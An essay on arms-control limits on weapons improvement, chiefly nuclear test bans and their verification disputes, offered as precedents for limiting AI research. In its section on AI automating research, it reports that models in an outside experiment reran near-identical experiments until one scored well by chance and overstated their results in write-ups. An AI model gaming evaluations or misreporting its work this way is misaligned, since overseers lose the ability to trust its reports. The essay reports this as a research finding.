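# Arms control limits on weapons improvement as precedents for limiting AI research

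## Limits on improvement and limits on numbers

In arms control, rival states agree to restrain their weapons. An encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, lists three main goals: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive, and to cut the cost of preparing for it. The best-known agreements capped the numbers of weapons such as missiles or warheads, while a smaller group limited how much weapons could be improved. Since 1963 states have agreed to restrict nuclear test explosions, test flights of new missiles, work on missile defences, the development of biological weapons and, in Iran's case, research on the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

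These agreements are relevant to the debate over limiting artificial intelligence (AI) research. AI systems have begun to help improve AI, and researchers and companies have proposed rules that would restrict AI research or cap the capabilities of AI systems. Such rules would have to limit improvement, which is harder to define and check than the number of weapons.

### Two kinds of limit on one missile

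A quantitative limit caps how many weapons, or how much material, a state may hold. A qualitative limit restricts research, development, testing or new designs to keep weapons from being improved. For long-range ballistic missiles, a treaty that allowed each side a thousand would set a quantitative limit, while one that allowed any number but banned test flights of new types would set a qualitative limit. Either kind can fail without the other. For example, if both sides replace a thousand single-warhead missiles with a thousand that carry ten warheads each, they still comply with the quantitative limit, but each can strike ten times as many targets.

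A missile passes through several stages before it reaches a silo or a submarine, and negotiators can attach a rule at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can see | An agreement with a rule at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists study fuels, alloys and guidance instruments | Very little; the work resembles civilian science | Iran nuclear deal |
| Development | Engineers settle a design and build a prototype | Little until the prototype leaves the laboratory | Biological Weapons Convention |
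| Testing | Crews fly the missile | The launch, the flight path and radio signals | Limits on missile flight tests |
| Production | Factories build it in quantity | Plants, deliveries and shipments | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Deployment | Military units receive it | Silos, bases and submarines | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty |

States check such rules in two main ways. With national technical means, a state monitors another from outside its territory, using satellites, radar, and seismometers that can detect underground explosions. On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors to places where the restricted activity could occur. Satellites and radar work well for monitoring silos and test flights, but they reveal almost nothing about a chemist's work in a laboratory, and even an inspector in the room may be unable to tell what that work is for.

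Weapons are hard to limit at the research stage partly because nobody may yet know what weapon the research will lead to. The physicist Kosta Tsipis described weapons as growing out of "building blocks", technologies that mature separately and then combine. The missile-carrying Polaris submarine depended on a compact nuclear reactor and on inertial guidance, which tracks position without outside signals. The modern cruise missile combined miniature electronics with a small, efficient jet engine. Anyone trying to identify either weapon at the research stage would have had to follow several fields at once and guess which would be combined.

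### Reasons for restraint, and Huntington's objection

States have had several reasons to want weapons to stop improving. One is that a new weapon can leave less time to make decisions. Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, compares ordinary cruise missiles, which need about 80 minutes to fly 1,500 kilometres, with hypersonic ones, which would need 9 to 15 minutes. A government with so little time to judge a warning is more likely to act on a false one.

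A new weapon can also make existing stocks obsolete, which gives the leading power its own reason to hold back improvements. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) gives the example of the Dreadnought, a British battleship armed throughout with heavy guns, which made earlier battleships obsolete. Britain had 63 of the older kind and Germany 26. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve Dreadnoughts and Germany nine, so the new ship had removed most of the British lead. The Royal Navy's traditional rule had been never to introduce an improvement that made its own fleet obsolete, and to build quickly if a rival did. Admiral John Fisher broke the rule because other navies were already planning similar ships. Huntington thinks he was right, since another navy would have built one first if Britain alone had held back.

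An agreement might have spared both countries the expense, but an offer to stop looks self-serving when it comes from the country that is ahead. Between 1905 and 1912, almost every initiative for an Anglo-German naval agreement came from London, and the Germans saw them as attempts to end the race when Britain's advantage was greatest. Huntington concludes that most disarmament proposals are another way of competing in the race.

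Huntington argues that a race in quality may be safer than a race in numbers. He compares a race in numbers to a marathon, in which the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and the side about to lose may decide to fight while it still can. He compares a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, because each new weapon puts both sides back at a starting line. Their strength therefore tends towards equality, which he thinks makes war less likely. He also argues that a race in numbers takes ever more money and men from civilian life, and that governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, whereas a race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones. British naval spending, for example, fell from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though the Dreadnought arrived during that period.

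History gives Huntington some support. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay with commentary in 1987, it listed thirteen arms races since 1840. Five had ended in war, and the editors classed four of those as purely quantitative and one as mixed. The sample is small, and the editors suggested another explanation for the pattern: governments that expect to fight soon buy large numbers of whatever weapons exist, while governments that expect peace have time for long research. If so, a buildup in numbers is a symptom of coming war, and steering a race towards quality would not prevent one. The editors also warned that short warning times, which better missiles had made shorter, could start a war that nobody wants.

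The weakest point in Huntington's case, at least for its use today, is the assumption that rivals will catch up before a lead becomes decisive. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb ten months after. Weapons took years to go from first design to use in quantity, long enough for knowledge of them to leak and for the other side to start its own programme. A technology that went from invention to full use in weeks would not give rivals that time.

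### Whether anyone can control research

Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence minister from 1960 to 1966, doubted that politicians could restrain weapons improvement. He said that scientists and technicians propose the new warhead, then the missile to carry it, and the generals pass their wishes upward. Leitenberg calls this "fatuous" in *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, the conclusion to a study of military research from the 1980s. He argues that governments hire the scientists, pose the questions and allocate the money. In his case study of the missile with several independently aimed warheads, he finds explicit policy interest at each step. He also disagrees with Tsipis, who thought that political leaders mostly choose among systems that research has already produced. Leitenberg replies that the first atomic and hydrogen bombs came from decisions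 at the top.

If he is right, governments can stop what they started, though his own history of anti-satellite weapons shows that a stop can be incomplete. American officials cancelled the most ambitious programmes in the early 1960s, but low-level research continued, much of it inside the missile defence programme. Between 1976 and 1982, that research supplied the means for a new anti-satellite weapon.

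The physicist Annette Schaper observes in *Arms Control at the Stage of Research and Development?* (1991) that states had generally reached agreement in one of three situations: after they had deployed a well-tested weapon, after research and development but before deployment, or when the weapon was so futuristic that no party seemed likely to build it soon. They had generally not agreed to limit research in progress. The usual explanation is that early research has both civilian and military uses, and nobody can tell which will predominate.

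Schaper tests that explanation on inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or particle beam compresses and heats a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The process could one day drive a power station, and it also reproduces, in miniature, some of the physics of a hydrogen bomb. Her measure is the gain G, the fusion energy released divided by the energy the beam delivers. A commercial reactor would need a G of at least 100 and five to ten small explosions every second, while many military experiments need a G of only 1 or less, about once a day. These needs call for different machines. A neodymium-glass laser delivers high energy in a single shot but must then cool for hours, so it suits weapons research but not a power station. Heavy-ion beams can fire repeatedly, as a power station requires. A country's choice of equipment is therefore good evidence of its aims, as are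 its budget requests, since no government funds such a project without a stated purpose. Schaper limits the claim to large, expensive, centrally organised research; a small team with ordinary equipment leaves no comparable evidence.

Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher, discusses preventive arms control, in which scientists assess what a new technology could do in war and states agree to limits before anyone deploys it. He finds elements of this approach in the nuclear test treaties, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. But he concedes that the general advance of military technology did not slow, probably because states facing a threat trusted their own strength more than cooperation. He is even more pessimistic about cyber weapons, because they are software, which anyone can copy, "defying numerical limits", and states can hide them more easily than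 missiles or aircraft.

### How AI improves, and how much of the work AI does

AI models are software too. Most of those at issue here are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous samples of it and, after further training, can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer as "agents". Their progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI models, counted in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Data is the material models learn from. Algorithms are the methods of training and running them, and algorithmic progress means improving those methods to get more capability from the same compute. Researchers do this by repeatedly having an idea, coding it, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems would do all of these steps. If those systems then designed and built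 their own more capable successors, the process would be recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity and are a poor guide to quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

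The experiments provide more evidence about research itself. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open task, agents looked for ways in which a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

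Models are weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic had picked the 129 moments for their room for improvement, so the lower figure is the more cautious guide to whether a model could run a project alone.

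An outside test published four months later gave a similar but starker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, and asked them to invent a better method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, or 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training, and it seems to have copied earlier work. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance, and both overstated their results in their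 write-ups. Newer models that apparently remembered the human paper still fell short of its method, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them.

This result comes from a single research problem, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

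AI research could still speed up a great deal with people in charge. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic from inside the company in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the fastest earlier sustained pace, where AI research by AI could plausibly explain the doubling. A company can double its pace by automating coding and experiments while people still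 choose the questions and invent the new methods. In Epoch's test, the models failed to invent a useful method even though people had set the question.

### Why counting would not settle the worry

Anthropic concluded from its figures that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It said it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that states can build verification systems for complex technology. It also admitted that such systems took decades to build and that training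 runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Because Anthropic is one of the leading developers, its offer invites the suspicion that Germans felt towards British naval proposals.

A rival has reason to fear the progress made between one visible model and the next. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a modest lead can compound, and the interval that Huntington counted on for catching up shrinks. Unlike a new warship, an improved model can run at once on chips already in place, and its owner may use it internally before anyone outside hears of it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Governments already treat access to such systems as a security matter. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on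 the Next Generation of AI*.

A limit on chips would restrain only one input to AI research. Suppose a treaty held two countries to 100,000 H100-equivalents each, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If one country then found a method that needed a third of the compute for the same result, its chips could do what would have taken 300,000 under the old method, and inspectors would still find it within the limit. The limit would still help, since experiments need compute too, but the rival would not know how much progress the country had made through better ideas. The rival would learn even less from a count of models, because one model can run as thousands of copies, and the count does not show how good the best model is or whether it is being used to design the next one.

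The rival would want to know how fast research is moving inside the other side's laboratory, and the evidence for that is hard to share. Anthropic gave METR deep access for its October study and let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

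## The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests

Seismometers on other continents can detect an underground nuclear explosion, which makes testing far easier to limit than work inside a laboratory. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the open air, and in 1974 they agreed to limit the yield, or explosive energy, of their underground tests to 150 kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons. The two governments then argued for more than a decade over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

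### What designers learn from a test

Designers can calculate how a new warhead should behave, but the calculation may be badly wrong. In 1954 the American test Bravo, in the Pacific, yielded about 15,000 kilotons, more than twice the prediction. *A Guide to the Nuclear Arms Control Treaties* (Thomson, 1999) describes how designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used tests. They were trying to use less plutonium and enriched uranium, to turn the hydrogen bomb into a weapon that aircraft and missiles could carry, and to fit warheads to each new delivery system. As the designs became more sophisticated, they needed explosions to confirm the physics. The armed forces also used the tests to study what nuclear weapons do to their targets.

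A successful test lets a laboratory certify a weapon before it is built in quantity. In 1987, the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory said that high-yield tests in the mid-1970s had provided enough data to certify the warheads of two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and a new bomb, the B83 (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). Designers can still calculate and draw up new weapons under a limit on testing, but the limit makes it harder to be confident that their newest designs will work.

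### The 1963 treaty moved testing underground

Concern about fallout did more than concern about weapons improvement to bring about the first limit on testing. Radioactive ash from the Bravo test landed on a Japanese fishing boat and sickened its crew, one of whom died, and scientists later found radioactive strontium far from any test site. By 1958 there were large demonstrations against testing. Negotiators in Geneva discussed a ban on all tests, but the Soviet Union refused the on-site inspections that American officials considered necessary to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. In 1959 President Eisenhower proposed exempting underground tests from the ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea at the time but accepted it in 1963.

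The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits nuclear explosions anywhere else if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The parties could check compliance with national technical means, since a bomb in the open air produces a fireball, a sound wave and fallout that instruments can detect from abroad.

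The treaty needed the approval of the US Senate, where Edward Teller of Livermore led the technical opposition because he feared that the ban would hold back missile defences. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, testified that experience in Nevada showed that tests of a megaton (1,000 kilotons) or more could be carried out underground, and that his laboratory could still supply a warhead for every delivery system the military expected to build. His testimony amounted to a promise that the treaty would not stop weapons from improving, and it helped to win the Senate's approval by 80 votes to 19.

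The test counts support his claim. The *Nuclear Testing Chronology* lists 298 tests worldwide up to the end of the 1950s, 706 in the 1960s, 550 in the 1970s and 439 in the 1980s. The yearly average was about 29 in the 1950s and 55 in the 1970s. Of the 1,030 American tests, 815 took place underground, and the other 215 all came before the treaty. France and China stayed outside the treaty and continued open-air testing for years. But the treaty largely solved the problem of fallout, and public pressure for a wider ban weakened with it.

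### Why 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They had hoped to sign an agreement on long-range missiles and bombers but could not finish one in time, and they still wanted something to show for the summit. The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, word came from Washington that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing below 150. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the American offer before the Soviets had answered it.

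Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits from abroad, so verification did not determine the choice. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would disrupt their own weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, whereas the Soviet Union was thought to have tested up to about 3,000 kilotons on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Thomson adds that 150 kilotons was enough for most of the likely uses of a long-range missile warhead.

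The limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976. The two-year delay was meant to leave time for negotiating a companion treaty on explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, but it also gave weapons designers time to test. The United States tested prototypes of its next generation of warheads at two to seven times the coming limit, and it assumed that the Soviet Union was doing much the same. Because nobody can predict a new device's yield exactly, the parties also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, a provision officials called the "whoops" clause.

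### From a tremor to a yield

In the 1970s the United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites and relied on seismometers outside the country, mostly more than 2,000 kilometres away. Analysts started with the P wave, the first wave to arrive, which passes through the body of the Earth much as sound passes through air. At each station they measured its height on the recording, A, in nanometres, and the time taken by one cycle, T, in seconds. From these they calculated a magnitude:

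magnitude = log(A/T) + C

The logarithm is to base 10, and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. They averaged the results from many stations and converted the average into a yield, Y, in kilotons, with a second formula:

magnitude = a + b log Y

Seismologists fit the constants a and b to past explosions of known yield, because they can't derive them from theory alone. For the United States, those explosions were mostly its own tests in Nevada and a few French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that carries P waves well. Equal explosions at the two sites therefore produce different magnitudes.

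The American government kept its constants secret, but *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives published values for both sites. For Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. For Semipalatinsk, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1.

| Constants used | log Y | Yield | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
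| Nevada | (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69 | about 491 kilotons | More than three times as large |
| Semipalatinsk | (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20 | about 158 kilotons | About 6% over, well within the measurement error |

An analyst who used the Nevada constants would report a flagrant violation when the Soviet site's constants would put the test within the limit. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third. American officials had reason to know well before the treaty that the Nevada constants could overstate yields at other sites. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

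Readings also scatter at random, even with the right constants. In the 1970s the United States put its overall uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that about 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even so, a country could not count on this uncertainty to hide a large violation. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and an equal chance of registering above 600. A country that cheated repeatedly would soon produce a reading too high to attribute to random error. Analysts can also reduce the scatter by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Combining three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5.

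Wrong constants do more harm, because they bias every reading in the same direction and further readings do not correct them. To guard against this, the treaty required each side to test only at designated sites and to hand over the yields of two past explosions from each geologically distinct area, so that the other could work out the right constants. But the exchange would begin only on ratification. The Senate put off ratification partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988. Even then, a sceptic could object that the treaty gave the Americans no independent way to check the yields the Soviets reported.

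### "Likely" violations

In 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government denied the charge. The following year, the office's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that its formula for estimating yields needed a correction for the difference between the US and Soviet test sites. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data supported, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

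According to the published constants, the two formulas differ by about 0.4 of a magnitude near 150 kilotons. Subtracting only half of that, 0.2, would put the estimate for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons at about 260 kilotons. The panel had chosen to risk false alarms rather than missed violations.

From 1981, the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and objected to the lack of verification guarantees. A Defense Department official told Congress in 1987 that most Soviet long-range missile warheads now yielded around 500 kilotons, so secret tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily useful. The accusers also noted that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become markedly larger after the treaty's first two years, which suggested to them that the Soviets had at first tested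 up to the limit and then exceeded it.

Seismologists replied that they could estimate the difference between the sites without Soviet help. Some seismic waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. If P waves from Nevada are weak relative to the surface waves from the same explosions, and P waves from Kazakhstan are not, the rock under Nevada must be absorbing the P waves. Such comparisons gave a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* applied the method to the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 and confirmed a large difference.

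Congress had its Office of Technology Assessment look into the dispute. The office's report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), includes calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the P waves alone gave yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging about 153. Adding surface waves where available lowered the average to about 150. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts used the same method. If a country tests right up to a limit, about half of the yield estimates for tests at the limit will come out above it.

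Statisticians at Livermore also found the Soviet record consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Their finding carries weight because Livermore designed warheads and had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the larger explosions in Kazakhstan fit a pattern similar to one seen there in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might simply have moved their bigger tests from Novaya Zemlya.

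Some of the accusers may have wanted the dispute to last. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a total test ban exaggerated verification problems to delay one. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, so the two works are not independent. But Van der Vink and Paine cite Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some in government liked the administration's preferred way of measuring yields because it would be useless for checking a total ban.

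### The Joint Verification Experiment

That preferred method was CORRTEX. A crew drills a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder at the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. This indicates the size of the explosion, because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

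CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, since it needed advance notice and a foreign crew at the site. It also needed calibration, because the conversion from shock speed to yield depends on the rock and on past American tests. An error of one metre in the distance to the device can shift the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could measure yield as accurately once somebody had calibrated the Soviet site, and that CORRTEX would be a good way to calibrate it.

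After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet Union became much more willing to admit foreigners. In 1986 it let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic stations around the Kazakh site. The two governments then agreed to settle their argument about measurement with an experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats design it. Each country would explode one device at its own site. Teams from both countries would measure the yield on site and compare the results with readings from distant seismometers.

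The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. TASS added that the Americans' own method showed that they had broken the limit. US officials replied that the test had been clearly below it. They were probably right, because the excess was well within CORRTEX's margin of error. But they were asking for the same allowance for error that their government had denied to Soviet tests for years.

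The second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, bore more directly on the old accusations. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated its yield from distant seismic readings, using calibration curves that seismologists had worked out before the experiment. They got 113 kilotons, very close to the measurements made on site. The result supported the formula under which nearly all earlier Soviet tests had been legal, though one explosion could not prove that all of them were. The White House instead emphasized CORRTEX. In a statement on the day of the test, held by the Reagan Library (1988), it said that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

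Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990. For tests above 50 kilotons, it let each side measure the other's explosions with cables on site or with seismometers, and inspect the hole that held the device. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September, and the Supreme Soviet did so in October by 347 to 0. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test on 24 October, and Thomson records just one use of the new rights before testing stopped, when Russian specialists verified an American test in 1992.

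### A shared scale, and freedom below the limit

In 1974 the negotiators agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons but not on how to measure a test's yield. A limit on any measured quantity needs an agreed instrument, an agreed way to convert its readings, reference cases whose true value both sides accept, and a rule for readings slightly over the limit. The two sides should have established the reference cases before the limit took effect, because once the accusations had begun, each had a reason to defend its own conversion method. Companies that propose to cap a measured AI capability face the same difficulty, since two laboratories can score the same capability differently.

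Experts can still disagree about a test's yield if they make different physical assumptions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. According to an assessment reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the faint tremor in question would correspond to a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT if it came from an ordinary buried explosion, or several hundred tonnes if the testers had muffled the explosion.

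The 1974 limit left tests below 150 kilotons legal, so better measurement would not have made it stricter. Between the spring of 1976 and the treaty's ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the test treaties had not prevented either country from developing new types of warheads and bombs.

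Even for larger weapons, designers found permitted ways to gain the improvements that the limit was meant to prevent. They became better at predicting a warhead's full yield from a smaller test. Missiles also became more accurate, which reduced the need for large warheads. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands half as far from a buried silo needs only about an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. President Carter had valued the limit so little that he withdrew the treaty from the Senate early in his term and tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests instead.

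## The comprehensive nuclear test ban and the turn to simulation

President Carter's talks on a total test ban ended in 1980 without a treaty. Negotiations began again in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The parties recognise in the preamble that ending nuclear explosions will serve disarmament, because it will constrain the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons and put a stop to work on advanced new kinds.

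Lawyers use a treaty's preamble to interpret it, but the preamble is not binding. The binding obligation is in Article I, which is much narrower. It forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies) and does not mention design work, computers or laboratory experiments. A weapons laboratory may design a new warhead, simulate it and test its parts, provided that it never causes a nuclear explosion. Evans (2020), in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?*, bases this reading on the wording, the drafting history and most governments' muted reaction to later experiments.

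### How the limit became zero

The five recognised nuclear powers wanted a ban that would leave their arsenals in working order. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, describes how they met in private to agree on what they called "activities not prohibited". They argued mostly about hydronuclear experiments, in which chemical explosives compress a bomb core that contains too little plutonium or uranium for the chain reaction to release much energy. Each government wanted a different legal limit on the energy released.

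| State | Largest yield it wanted to keep legal in 1994 | Its reason or public position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms of TNT | A margin for error, which officials described as zero |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms | Safety and reliability of existing warheads |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | Continued hydronuclear experiments |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes | Data for computer simulation |
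| China | About 500 tonnes, if there had to be a threshold | In public, no yield at all for weapons tests, but an exemption for "peaceful" explosions |

The American figure, 1.8 kilograms of TNT, came from a safety rule. Engineers call a warhead "one-point safe" if a sharp blow, such as a bullet strike, has less than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear yield above that amount. The highest figure in the table is nearly 280,000 times the American one.

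In 1995 the Pentagon pressed for the treaty to allow explosions of up to 500 tonnes. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, replied that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes would let designers study fusion and partly check new weapons, including the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. An exemption meant for safety would therefore have allowed some of the improvement the treaty was supposed to prevent. Cochran and Paine also thought that such tests added little to the safety of existing warheads. The JASON group, scientists who advise the US government, reached a similar conclusion about safety in a report that August.

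In 1994 supporters of an exemption for very small explosions said that a ban on them would be too hard to verify. From early 1995 opponents answered that legal small explosions would make larger illegal ones harder to identify, because crews prepare for both in much the same way at the same sites.

In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out up to eight more nuclear tests in the Pacific. Protesters marched in several countries, shoppers boycotted French wine, and American campaigners sent the White House and the Department of Energy more than 35,000 letters and messages in under two months. On 10 August, France told the conference that it would accept a complete ban. President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September, China in March 1996 and Russia that May.

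Johnson gives campaigners most of the credit. She had coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban work until 1992 and reported on the talks for a group of British organisations, so she was not a neutral observer. Her account also supports a simpler explanation. The nuclear powers could not agree on a yield limit, and by mid-1995 the other delegations would not accept any limit above zero. A zero limit also avoided the kind of dispute that had followed the 150-kiloton limit, because inspectors would only have to show that a nuclear explosion had taken place, not that a Soviet test had yielded 158 kilotons rather than 149.

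The Arms Control Association's *CTB Treaty Executive Summary* explains that the treaty's zero-yield meaning rests on the negotiating record. The word "zero" does not appear in Article I. The negotiators adopted an Australian draft that left "explosion" undefined, and China withdrew its own phrase about the release of nuclear energy.

Clinton also attached six conditions, which he called safeguards. The United States would pay for a long-term programme to maintain its warheads without testing, keep its weapons laboratories modern and retain a basic ability to resume test explosions. It would also improve its monitoring and intelligence. If officials could no longer certify a crucial type of warhead, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. Russia later announced a nearly identical list.

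### Proposals to ban more than the explosion

Germany and Sweden proposed that the treaty ban preparing for a test as well as carrying one out, so that monitors could act before an explosion. France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Australia objected that preparations would be hard to distinguish from legitimate work and costly to verify. Sweden's ambassador conceded the difficulty but argued that the treaty should at least ban direct preparations. Iran proposed closing the test sites altogether, but the United States refused because its sites were also research laboratories.

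Indonesia went furthest and asked for a ban on testing by supercomputer. In 1995 it formally proposed banning all nuclear weapons testing, explosive or not, but it later gave way for the sake of consensus. India proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material. This would have covered hydronuclear experiments and inertial confinement fusion, the laser technique that Schaper had examined in 1991 and that India itself wanted to develop. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly ridiculed the draft.

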